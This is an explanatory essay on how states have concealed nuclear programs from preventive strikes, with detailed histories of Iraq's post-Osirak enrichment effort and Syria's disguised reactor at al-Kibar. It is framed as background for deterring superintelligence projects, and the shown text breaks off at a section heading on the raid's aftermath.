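# How States Hide Nuclear Programs from Preventive Attack, and What This Implies for AI Deterrence

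## What a nuclear weapons program needs, and why rivals attack early

A nuclear weapons program is a state's effort to make nuclear explosives and the means to deliver them. Most of the work is industrial and takes years, and rivals have more than once bombed such programs before they produced a weapon. States that fear such attacks have kept their plants secret, dug them into mountains or spread the work over many sites, and other states have developed ways to find them. This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some strategists propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Like the threat of an air raid on a reactor, this threat works only if rivals can detect the project in time.

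### Two routes to fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, divides the work into three stages: producing this material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. Producing the material is the hardest stage and, apart from a nuclear test, the easiest to detect from outside. A state could in principle buy or steal the material, or divert it from a civilian nuclear industry under inspection. Otherwise it has to make its own, which it can do in two ways.

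One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist Holdren, describes how gas centrifuges do this. Each machine spins a uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outward, and the gas left near the axis, which is richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% uranium-235 and as weapons-grade at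 about 90%.

The other way is to run a reactor and then reprocess its fuel. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the used fuel. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state that takes this route can do without enrichment, but it needs two large installations instead of one.

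### What each route leaves visible

The first sign of a reactor is its heat. By the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time makes about 10 kg a year. The site needs enough cooling equipment to release all 30 megawatts, usually into a river or the air.

A centrifuge plant is far easier to hide than a reactor. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimated that a plant making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year needs about 200 kilowatts of power and 500 square meters of floor, a little more than a basketball court. By international inspectors' measure, the reactor and the centrifuge plant would each make roughly one bomb's worth of material a year, but the reactor would give off about 150 times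 as much power as the centrifuges draw.

Enrichment used to be harder to hide. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, recalled that it once took nearly three times the electricity of Detroit. By the 1960s, he wrote, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a one-bomb-a-year centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator (passage reproduced in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. These figures describe what is technically possible, and real programs have been slower. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not produce its first minute quantities of enriched uranium in a full cascade until 2006.

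The two routes differ just as sharply in what they release. Reprocessing means cutting up and dissolving used fuel, which frees radioactive gases. Habib explains that the gas in a centrifuge plant is kept below atmospheric pressure, so a leaky pipe sucks air in and lets almost nothing out. Satellite images can show the layout of such a plant, but only to someone who already knows roughly where to look. Holdren therefore judges reprocessing harder to conceal and protect than enrichment, and more dangerous to operate.

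Imports are harder to rank. India's 1974 nuclear test led a group of industrial states, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to restrict sales of reactors, reprocessing equipment and enrichment plants, and few states have since been able to buy a complete installation without accepting inspections. A state that builds its own plant still tends to need foreign alloys, machine tools, furnaces and power supplies. Many of these have ordinary civilian uses, and the group brought 65 categories of them under control only in 1992, after inspectors had seen how much Iraq had bought. A centrifuge program emits so little that its purchases may be the clearest sign of it.

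### A bomb's worth, and why 60% is nearly 90%

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, count nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for processing losses (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

| Material | One significant quantity |
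|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 |

Moore objects to the common reading of these figures as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which starts from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA uses its figures to plan inspections. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert one significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of visits, which member states would have to pay for.

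How close a stock of uranium is to a weapon depends on its enrichment as well as its weight. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the number of centrifuges, their separating power and the time they run. Enrichment percentages understate progress, because uranium at 60% has already received almost all the separative work needed to reach 90%.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To enrich this uranium to 60% uranium-235, a plant must remove about 988 of the heavier atoms, leaving fewer than five. To reach 90%, it must remove only about four more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and separative work does not exactly track the number of atoms removed, but most of the work still comes before 60%.

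Holdren's figures show how much uranium and work enrichment takes. To make 1 kg of product, a plant needs (p − t)/(f − t) kg of feed, where p, f and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With 0.3% left in the waste, making 1 kg of 93% uranium takes 232 kg of natural uranium and 202 separative work units (SWU). Starting from 60% uranium, making that kilogram takes 1.55 kg of feed and 5.3 SWU. Enriching natural uranium to 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, already accounts for 71% of the work needed to reach 93%.

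The most important case is Iran, which held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the eve of the June 2025 strikes. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that Iran had used about 55,330 separative work units (SWU) to produce it and would need only 564 more to bring it all to 90%, so 99% of the work was done. Holdren puts the share at 97%, because he assumes enrichment to 93% and the extraction of more uranium-235 from the waste. By either calculation, the large, visible part of the enrichment is already over. Goldston estimates that a single cascade of 175 advanced Iranian centrifuges could turn 60% uranium into one weapon's worth of 90% material every 25 days. A stock at 60% therefore lets a secret plant be smaller and easier to hide, as Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out.

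### What inspectors may see

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, which the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then compare the operators' accounts with what they find, install seals and cameras, and take samples. They also check the design of declared plants, during and after construction, for changes that would allow unreported work.

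Under this basic arrangement, which the IAEA calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement, routine inspectors have limited access even inside a declared plant. The IAEA describes their access as limited to "strategic points", the places through which declared material should pass. If a state's information seems inadequate, the agency may request a special inspection elsewhere, but it rarely used this power. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1993 that the treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license" to look for undeclared plants, and that they had never carried out a special inspection at one outside Iraq. When the agency first formally requested such an inspection, in North Korea in early 1993, North Korea refused.

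The design suited its original purpose, which was to catch a state diverting material from its civilian industry. Good bookkeeping can reveal that kind of diversion, but not a separate plant running on undeclared uranium, since neither appears in the books. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA cited the discovery of that program, together with later events in North Korea, as the reason verification had to cover undeclared activities as well. In the terms of the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the old system checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and the reforms that began in 1993 were meant to check whether it was also complete.

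Some of those reforms needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can adopt to grant it. A state that adopts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. They may take environmental samples at places the state never declared, though sampling across a wide area needs the board's approval.

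Adopting the Additional Protocol is voluntary. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that at the end of 2024, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement. Neither kind of safeguards can stop a state that is determined to build a weapon. A treaty member can accumulate nuclear material under inspection and then withdraw. Inspectors warn other governments, which then decide how to respond.

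### Preventive strikes and the window of vulnerability

A government may respond to a warning by bombing. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, while a pre-emptive strike aims to blunt an attack the striker believes is imminent. A government that pre-empts can point to forces on the move, but one that strikes preventively has only a forecast of what a plant will produce and what its owner will do with the product. That forecast can be hard to make because enrichment plants also make reactor fuel. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted enrichment for several reasons, including the option of building a weapon.

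Most attacks on nuclear programs are preventive. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) treats Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as preventive. The 2026 US strikes on Iran also fit the definition, since President Trump named preventing Iran from developing nuclear weapons as one of their goals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*.

The argument for striking early is that a state can't build a nuclear weapon without reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment halls, which are few, expensive and fixed in place. Once these plants have produced enough fissile material, the remaining targets are much harder to find and destroy. A significant quantity of the material weighs some tens of kilograms at most and can be moved by truck, and making weapon components and assembling a few bombs leaves far fewer traces than producing the material did. Once the state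 has a working weapon, the attacker also risks retaliation. Goldston gives the example of Iran, which would have a formidable deterrent after a single successful test if it had material for eight more weapons in reserve.

A program therefore passes through a window of vulnerability. The window opens when the program has something worth bombing and closes when the state has a usable weapon, or has hidden enough material that bombing the plants no longer matters. Until then, the state bears the cost and danger of a weapons program without the protection of a weapon.

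Concealment is most valuable in that interval. Suppose a program takes eight years, and its rivals need one year to get from first suspicion to an air raid. If they become suspicious in the third year, they can choose when to attack, but if the secret holds into the eighth year, they are too late. But secrecy is expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full-scale domestic program, especially a clandestine one without outside expertise, could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal effort made largely in the open or with foreign help.

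The window for attack also depends on the route to a weapon. A reactor takes years to build and must then run before there is any plutonium to extract, so it is exposed for a long time. An attacker has a reason to strike before it starts running, because bombing a reactor that has operated could scatter radioactive waste. An enrichment program with a stock of uranium enriched to 60% needs only weeks to enrich it to weapons grade, and it can do that work in a small building.

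The main attacks on the Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian programs are these:

- **1981:** Israel bombs the Osirak reactor in Iraq.
- **1991:** A US-led coalition bombs Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War.
- **2007:** Israel destroys a reactor under construction at al-Kibar in Syria.
- **2025:** Israel and the United States strike Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June.
- **2026:** A new war, which began on February 28, brings further strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News reported.

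## Iraq after 1981: many sites, parallel methods and misled inspectors

The Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was publicly known. Over the next ten years, Iraq built a much larger nuclear program at undeclared sites, and other governments learned its true extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

### The Osirak reactor

In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from France. The reactor, called Osirak by the French and Tammuz-1 by the Iraqis, stood at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactor would have run under IAEA safeguards, but Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel first tried to persuade France and the United States to stop the project. In spring 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core,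 which was awaiting shipment in the French town of La Seyne-sur-Mer, but only damaged it. Iranian jets hit secondary buildings at Tuwaitha in September 1980. On June 7, 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced a year differ by a factor of about four. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq later declared its scientists had put the maximum at 2 kg. Unofficial French estimates were about 4 kg and Israeli ones about 8 kg. The usual rule of thumb gives about 13 kg for a reactor of this power, but it suits reactors that run on natural uranium. Osirak's highly enriched fuel contained little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium, so Iraq would have had to place extra uranium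 in or around the core.

Iraq's intentions are harder to establish. Albright, who took part in the later inspections, reports that Iraq is thought to have bought foreign facilities in the 1970s either to misuse them or to copy them in secret. Iraq denied this. Its scientists had also begun to look at enrichment before the raid, but Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed several of them, called the effort in those years "both directionless and disorganized". Both accounts could be right, since a ruler can want a bomb for years without ordering or funding a program to build one.

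### From one reactor to several enrichment methods

After the raid, a government task force debated whether Iraq should leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kay (1993), who led three of the postwar inspections, learned that the diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would draw attention, while the scientists wanted to leave because membership had not protected the reactor. Saddam Hussein asked the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar whether membership would hinder a secret program. Jaffar said it would not, and Iraq stayed in.

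In late 1981 Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium in secret and put Jaffar in charge. His first choice was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War in machines called calutrons. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The radius of the curve grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238, which is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, follows a circle about 0.6% wider. In Iraq's largest machines, where the radius was 1.2 meters, the two kinds of atom would land about 15 millimeters apart after half a turn, and separate pockets would collect them.

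The United States gave up the method because it is slow and costly and needs many workers. But it had advantages for Iraq, because much of the design work was in the open literature and no export control list covered the main equipment. The machines also had no fast-moving parts, so inexperienced engineers could build them, and when one broke down, the others could keep running.

Besides calutrons, Iraq worked on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and later on chemical enrichment, mainly to supply the calutrons with slightly enriched feed. In 1981 its experts thought centrifuges were too difficult. That changed after August 1987, when the diffusion group, at odds with Jaffar, moved to its own site at Rashidiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, supervised the group there, and his arms-buying contacts led it to German centrifuge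 experts. According to the timeline of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, German engineers supplied centrifuge design data in August 1988, and Kamel took control of the whole weapons program that November. In January 1989 Jaffar's organization became Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3.

Iraq also tried to replace Osirak. Talks with France failed, and from the mid-1980s Iraqi engineers studied building their own 40-megawatt natural-uranium reactor, Project 182. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA reports, states that Iraq let the project lapse in mid-1988 because the calutrons had priority for resources. Iraq had also studied putting reactors and other plants underground, solely to protect them from air attack, but rejected the idea as too expensive. Its plants were therefore built on the surface and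 depended on secrecy for protection.

Estimates of the program's size vary widely, perhaps because they count different things. FAS's *Deception Activities* puts the workforce at more than 20,000, including 7,000 scientists and engineers, while FAS's *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* counts only about 7,000 people in PC-3 and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission together. *Deception Activities* puts the program's cost at $7–10 billion, and Kay put it at $7–12 billion. Albright puts the cost of the enrichment work alone at more than $1 billion.

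| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, near Baghdad | Research, including prototype calutrons | About 640 g of uranium produced, at 7% on average |
| Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | First calutron plant | 8 of 90 separators in place |
| Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad | Twin of Tarmiya | Buildings 80–90% complete, no separators |
| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Feed material for the calutrons | Built by 1990 |
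| Rashidiya, Baghdad | Centrifuge development | Prototype tested |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge manufacture | No large-scale production yet |
| Al Atheer | Weapon development | Design unfinished |

The calutrons worked badly. Tarmiya's best month was November 1990, when its eight separators yielded about 150 g of uranium enriched to 4% on average. Albright calculated that this was about 5% of what the design called for. All the calutrons together made about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium from 1988 to the end of 1990, of which 7.3 g counted as highly enriched. The centrifuge group planned a plant of 1,000 machines that would make 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, but was still a few years from having one.

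### How Iraq hid the plants

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage area. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992) reports that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1987 Iraq ran its prototype calutrons elsewhere on the site, in building 80. It had declared no nuclear material there, so routine inspectors had no reason to go in. *Deception Activities* adds that the Israeli raid had caused so much tension among the IAEA's Middle Eastern members that the agency found it harder to press Iraq.

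Tarmiya was too big to hide from satellites, so Iraq made it look unimportant. The site had no security fence or air defenses, because it lay inside a large military zone that already kept people out. Its power lines ran underground from a substation that Albright puts about half a kilometer away, FAS several kilometers, and Kay 25 km. All three agree that no visible power supply matched the plant's needs. Iraq also fitted triple filters to the building where it would recover uranium from used calutron parts, to keep traces of the work out of the air outside.

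Kay thought Iraq knew what photo interpreters looked for. A spy had given the Soviet Union secret data on American satellites, and the data later reached Iraq. During the Iran–Iraq war, the United States also gave Iraq intelligence from which Iraqi officers could work out how it had been collected. The concealment worked at Tarmiya, at least. Before the 1991 war, American analysts had a weak report from a human source that the site might be nuclear, but they did not believe it because they saw no fence, guns or power supply in the pictures.

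Foreign companies did much of the work without knowing its purpose. A Yugoslav state firm designed and built Tarmiya, which it believed was a factory for heavy military equipment, under a contract worth over $100 million. According to exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*, a case study of Iraq's purchases, the nuclear program first dealt with the firm only through an Iraqi military company, and later sent an engineer who posed as one of that company's supervisors. The plans never left the Iraqi company's offices. Once the builders handed over a group of buildings, they could not go back in, so they never saw a calutron.

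Iraq bought parts in a similar way. The magnets needed huge pieces of soft iron, which European foundries supplied in rough form and Iraqi workshops machined to shape. One foundry received an order for six pieces from an Iraqi electrical company. At about the same time, another European firm ordered 28 pieces, six of them identical to the Iraqi ones. High-voltage power supplies were riskier to buy, since few companies make them and Tarmiya needed almost 1,500. Iraq bought about 40 in small lots from seven manufacturers, under cover stories, and copied some at home. It settled for graphite just below the grade that needed an export permit. It also bought hundreds of tonnes of hollow copper conductor from a Finnish firm. The conductor was so specialized that the Iraqis expected questions, but the firm apparently never asked any.

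Front companies and part-owned firms supplied other needs. The expatriate businessman Anees Wadi set up companies across Europe, and exportcontrols.info records that his British firm bought 75 items for the diffusion and early centrifuge work for about £1.25 million. In 1987 Iraq bought a share of H+H Metalform, a German machine maker that later supplied the centrifuge program, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The Iraqi intelligence service also had a front company. Iraqi officials at first denied that the service had bought anything for the program, then said that its role had been too small to remember. They claimed that only seven of its 30 or so contracts had gone through, according to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997).

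The same officials said that PC-3 had avoided foreign help because the risk of exposure outweighed the technical gain. Jaffar's group imported a great deal, but mostly ordinary industrial goods, and it made much of the specialized equipment in Iraq. The centrifuge group relied on German experts and sensitive imported parts. By the spring of 1991 foreign governments suspected Iraq of a centrifuge program, and the first inspection team set out to find it. The calutrons, on which Iraq had made more progress, came as a surprise. The centrifuge group's dependence on foreign help probably explains part of the difference. Kay offered another reason, "mirror imaging": analysts expect other states to do things the way their own state did, and no analyst expected a new bomb program to revive a method the United States had dropped in the 1940s.

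Ash Sharqat was a backup in case this secrecy failed. Only Iraqis built it, using Tarmiya's plans. Iraq said that Ash Sharqat would replace Tarmiya if an attack destroyed that site, and would otherwise double the output. Iraq originally planned to start the two plants at about the same time, but gave that up in early 1990 because it had too few trained people even for Tarmiya and too little housing at the isolated second site. When Ash Sharqat was bombed in 1991, it had no separators, so it could not have taken over from Tarmiya.

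### What bombers and inspectors found in 1991

At Tuwaitha the coalition knew where to aim. Thorne, who arrived with the IAEA's inspectors, wrote that every important building had been hit in its exact center. Tarmiya was only on a secondary target list. By Kay's account, a pilot with leftover bombs happened to hit it, and no one photographed the damage for 48 hours. The pictures showed five huge cranes and more than 100 people pulling objects like giant frisbees out of the wreckage. The military could not tell what the objects were and bombed the site again to be safe. Kay told this secondhand in a talk, but he was well placed to ask the people involved.

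Iraq had meanwhile moved what it could. At the height of the bombing, its staff took irradiated highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. Iraq itself tried to blow up some of the calutron magnets, but they were too thick.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its material and equipment usable for nuclear weapons, and the IAEA formed an Action Team to inspect and remove them. Before the war the agency had known only the inspected parts of Tuwaitha. A map that Thorne published in January 1992 shows about 20 sites, including mines and ordinary factories that made parts. Aircraft had hit Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat as well as Tuwaitha, but the later discoveries show that nobody could have drawn up a complete target list before the war. Even the map, published after eight months of inspections, does not include Rashidiya.

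The first inspection team, in May 1991, found the suspected buildings stripped. Someone had wrecked some of them further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the traces. Iraq said Tarmiya had made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that the site had drawn far more electricity than such a factory would need and was full of identical distribution cabinets.

As soon as the team had left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha and taking them away. At about the same time, information surfaced about a calutron program, and veterans of the American wartime program studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The second team, led by Kay, went after the discs, which were calutron magnets. Guards turned it away from a military camp at Abu Ghraib, and when it got in three days later, the equipment was gone. Intelligence then indicated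 that the equipment was at another camp, near Falluja, where the team arrived without notice on June 28. While officers argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy trucks, many with uncovered loads. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* records that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors still photographed the convoy.

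On July 7, facing a Security Council deadline and the prospect of tighter sanctions, Iraq declared its calutron, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. It kept denying any work on a weapon until mid-October, although inspectors had seized documents in September that proved otherwise. The Action Team eventually destroyed more than 50,000 square meters of floor space with explosives. It could do so because Iraq had lost a war and had to let inspectors in, which was not true in the 1980s.

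### Did the raid speed Iraq up or slow it down?

Braut-Hegghammer holds that the 1981 raid triggered a weapons program where none had existed, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did not delay Iraq much and may have sped it up. In *Osirak Revisited*, Lewis (2005) checked Reiter's case against its footnotes. Defenders of the raid answer that it blocked the plutonium route just before Iraq could use it. Israel claimed to have set Iraq back at least a decade, and Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing".

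Israel estimated that Osirak could have made 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity, in one year, while Iraq's estimate was four years. Both estimates assume that Iraq could run the reactor to make as much plutonium as possible and that nobody would stop it. But France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected such use, and IAEA inspectors would have visited. According to Lewis, Iraqi scientists later said that inspectors could have detected either secret plutonium production or theft of the fuel, and that neither would have yielded much. He reports that a 1981 IAEA analysis supported these claims.

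Two later events weaken that assurance. At Tuwaitha, Iraq secretly separated about 5 g of plutonium from material it had irradiated in a smaller reactor, and the IAEA learned of it only when Iraq declared it in July 1991. However, a bomb would have required about 1,600 times as much plutonium and a far bigger reprocessing plant than Iraq ever had. More troubling, in August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash program to take the safeguarded highly enriched fuel it still held and build a weapon within six months, about the interval between routine inspections. By January 1991 the work was months behind schedule, and bombing then ended it. If Osirak had been operating, Iraq would have had more fuel to seize.

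So the defenders have a case that Osirak was dangerous, but their claim about delay is weaker because it compares the calutrons with a plutonium program that Iraq had not organized. Once Iraq did organize a program, it was slow. Albright thought Iraq could not have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992, or before mid-1993 without enriched feed, and probably would have taken at least a year or two longer. Wisconsin Project (1993) told Congress that Kay and another inspector, Jay Davis, estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from its first critical mass when it invaded Kuwait. By either estimate, Iraq was getting closer to a bomb in 1990, and its invasion of Kuwait led to the program's end.

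Most of the evidence that the raid started the program comes from the people who ran it. Jaffar told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the attack. He and his colleagues had a motive to present it as self-defense, and Iraq's earlier enrichment studies show that its interest predated the raid. But the formal decision, the new office and the choice of methods all came within months of the bombing, which supports their account. The raid seems to have triggered the program's organization and funding, though probably not the ambition behind it.

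Lewis wrote that he would rather face a reactor under safeguards than a secret enrichment program. He was surely right from the standpoint of a rival that means to strike in time. Israel knew in 1981 where Iraq's reactor was and roughly when it would start. Tarmiya was already enriching uranium in 1990, but no foreign government is known to have understood what the plant was for.

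## Syria at al-Kibar: a reactor disguised as an ordinary building

Around 2001, Syria began building a plutonium reactor in a canyon beside the Euphrates, in the desert province of Deir ez-Zor. Like Iraq at Tarmiya, it built above ground and relied on nobody recognizing the plant. Israel destroyed the building, near a town called al-Kibar, on September 6, 2007, shortly before the reactor could have started up. The government of Bashar al-Assad, which fell in December 2024, always denied that the building had been a reactor.

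### A copy of Yongbyon behind false walls

Much of the public evidence comes from the US government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 24, 2008). The officials spoke anonymously for the government and showed reporters photographs of the site. The reactor used carbon dioxide for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, a design that can run on natural uranium. North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon is the same type, and the officials said no other country had built one in 35 years. The Syrian copy had no equipment to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research.

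CIA Director Michael Hayden estimated that the al-Kibar reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Lewis, in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, noted that the CIA put Yongbyon's output at about 6 kg a year, and thought it a stretch to call that enough for two weapons. Six kilograms is between the US Department of Energy's and the IAEA's figures for the plutonium needed for one bomb.

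A finished copy of Yongbyon would have been easy to recognize from above, so the Syrians changed its outline. Once the main hall was up, they added thin curtain walls and a light roof that made it look like a plain box. The canyon hid the building from most directions, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

The reactor's heat was harder to hide. Yongbyon had a cooling tower, which North Korea blew up in June 2008, and a tall stack for venting carbon dioxide. Al-Kibar had neither. Instead, pipes ran up the canyon from a pump house on the Euphrates to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent the water through heat exchangers in the reactor building, and another pipe would have returned the hot water to the river. The hidden ventilation system misled a specialist blogger. *Arms Control Wonk* (2008) had argued that if the building was a reactor, it could not be near completion,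 because it had no stack. The blogger withdrew the argument after reading an analysis by Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. According to *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a press account of that analysis, they wrote that Syrian engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the cooling, the ventilation and the power lines.

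Syria also left the site without air defenses. Missile batteries around a lone building in the desert would have drawn attention to it. In April 2008, Assad cited their absence to the Qatari newspaper Al-Watan as evidence that the site was not nuclear. But the lack of air defenses also left the reactor exposed to attack once Israel knew what it was. The reactor was not buried under rock either, and Syria had no second one.

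Few Syrians seem to have known about the project. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* describes Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, a reclusive aide to Assad, as central to the project, and cites US documents and Israeli accounts that connect him to Syria's strategic weapons programs.

### From suspicious visits to photographs of the reactor hall

In 2001 the United States began collecting information on contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, which were the first clues. Analysts then reread older reports they had not understood and concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. In 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor. By 2003 American analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear because of who was taking part, but they did not know what the two countries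 were building or where. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) dates Israel's concerns to December 2003.

Signs of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor emerged in 2005. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the river, but they could not tell what it was for. They saw no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system. The only good older images also showed the building with its exterior finished, which hid the shape that would have identified it as a reactor.

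The United States learned what the building was in spring 2007, when it acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, at different stages of construction. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and, in the floor of the hall, a grid of tubes for fuel and control rods similar to the one at Yongbyon. Some were taken before the curtain walls went up.

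Analysts first had to establish that the photographs showed the building in the satellite images, so they matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls. They traced a ventilation duct in one interior photograph out through a window, then found the same duct at the same window in the satellite images. They also built a three-dimensional computer model from the photographs, which they could later compare with the ruins.

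Who obtained the photographs, and how, is less certain than what they show. When asked whether another country had supplied them, the officials would say only that the United States had "acquired" them. Press accounts based on unnamed sources credit Israel with obtaining them early in 2007. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, notes that the story of the raid came mainly from leaks by US and Israeli officials.

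Syria's camouflage worked against satellites. American analysts could see the reactor building for perhaps a year or more but couldn't identify it, and they had looked there only because they were already following the North Koreans.

### Certain of the reactor, unsure of the weapon

US intelligence gave President George W. Bush four judgments, and its confidence in them varied:

| Judgment | Confidence when Israel struck |
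|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the strike |
| The reactor's plutonium was for weapons | Low |

The officials also believed the last judgment, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium and doubted that Syria would have taken on the expense and political risk for anything less than a bomb. But nobody had found any work on a weapon. There was also no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, and one official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without one. The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement* also attributes the low confidence partly to the lack of a reprocessing plant.

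A senior intelligence official said that the strict separation of evidence from assessment reflected lessons from "previous experience". He did not say which experience, but he most likely meant Iraq, which the United States had invaded in 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. The administration was firmer in public. On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) cited "good reason to believe" that the reactor was "not intended for peaceful purposes".

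Before the raid, Washington had considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it began operating. Officials did not cite their low confidence that Syria had a weapons program as a reason for preferring this approach, but it would have been a good one. If Bush had ordered an attack, he would have had to justify it by a Syrian bomb program that his own agencies could not document.

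Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and did not want to rely on diplomacy. It also had little time. By early August 2007 the pipeline and pump house looked finished from outside, and American analysts could see nothing more that Syria had to build. They had to assume that the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely first. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have risked scattering radioactive material. A diplomatic approach would also have alerted Syria that its secret was out, and Syria could then have brought in air defenses or hurried to load the fuel.

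American officials said that Israel decided alone, without asking for or receiving a "green light" from the United States. The two countries had shared intelligence about the reactor, but the officials said the United States had not helped with targeting. Israel's low tolerance for the risk seems to explain the two governments' different decisions better than any difference in what they knew.

### The raid, the silence and the cleanup

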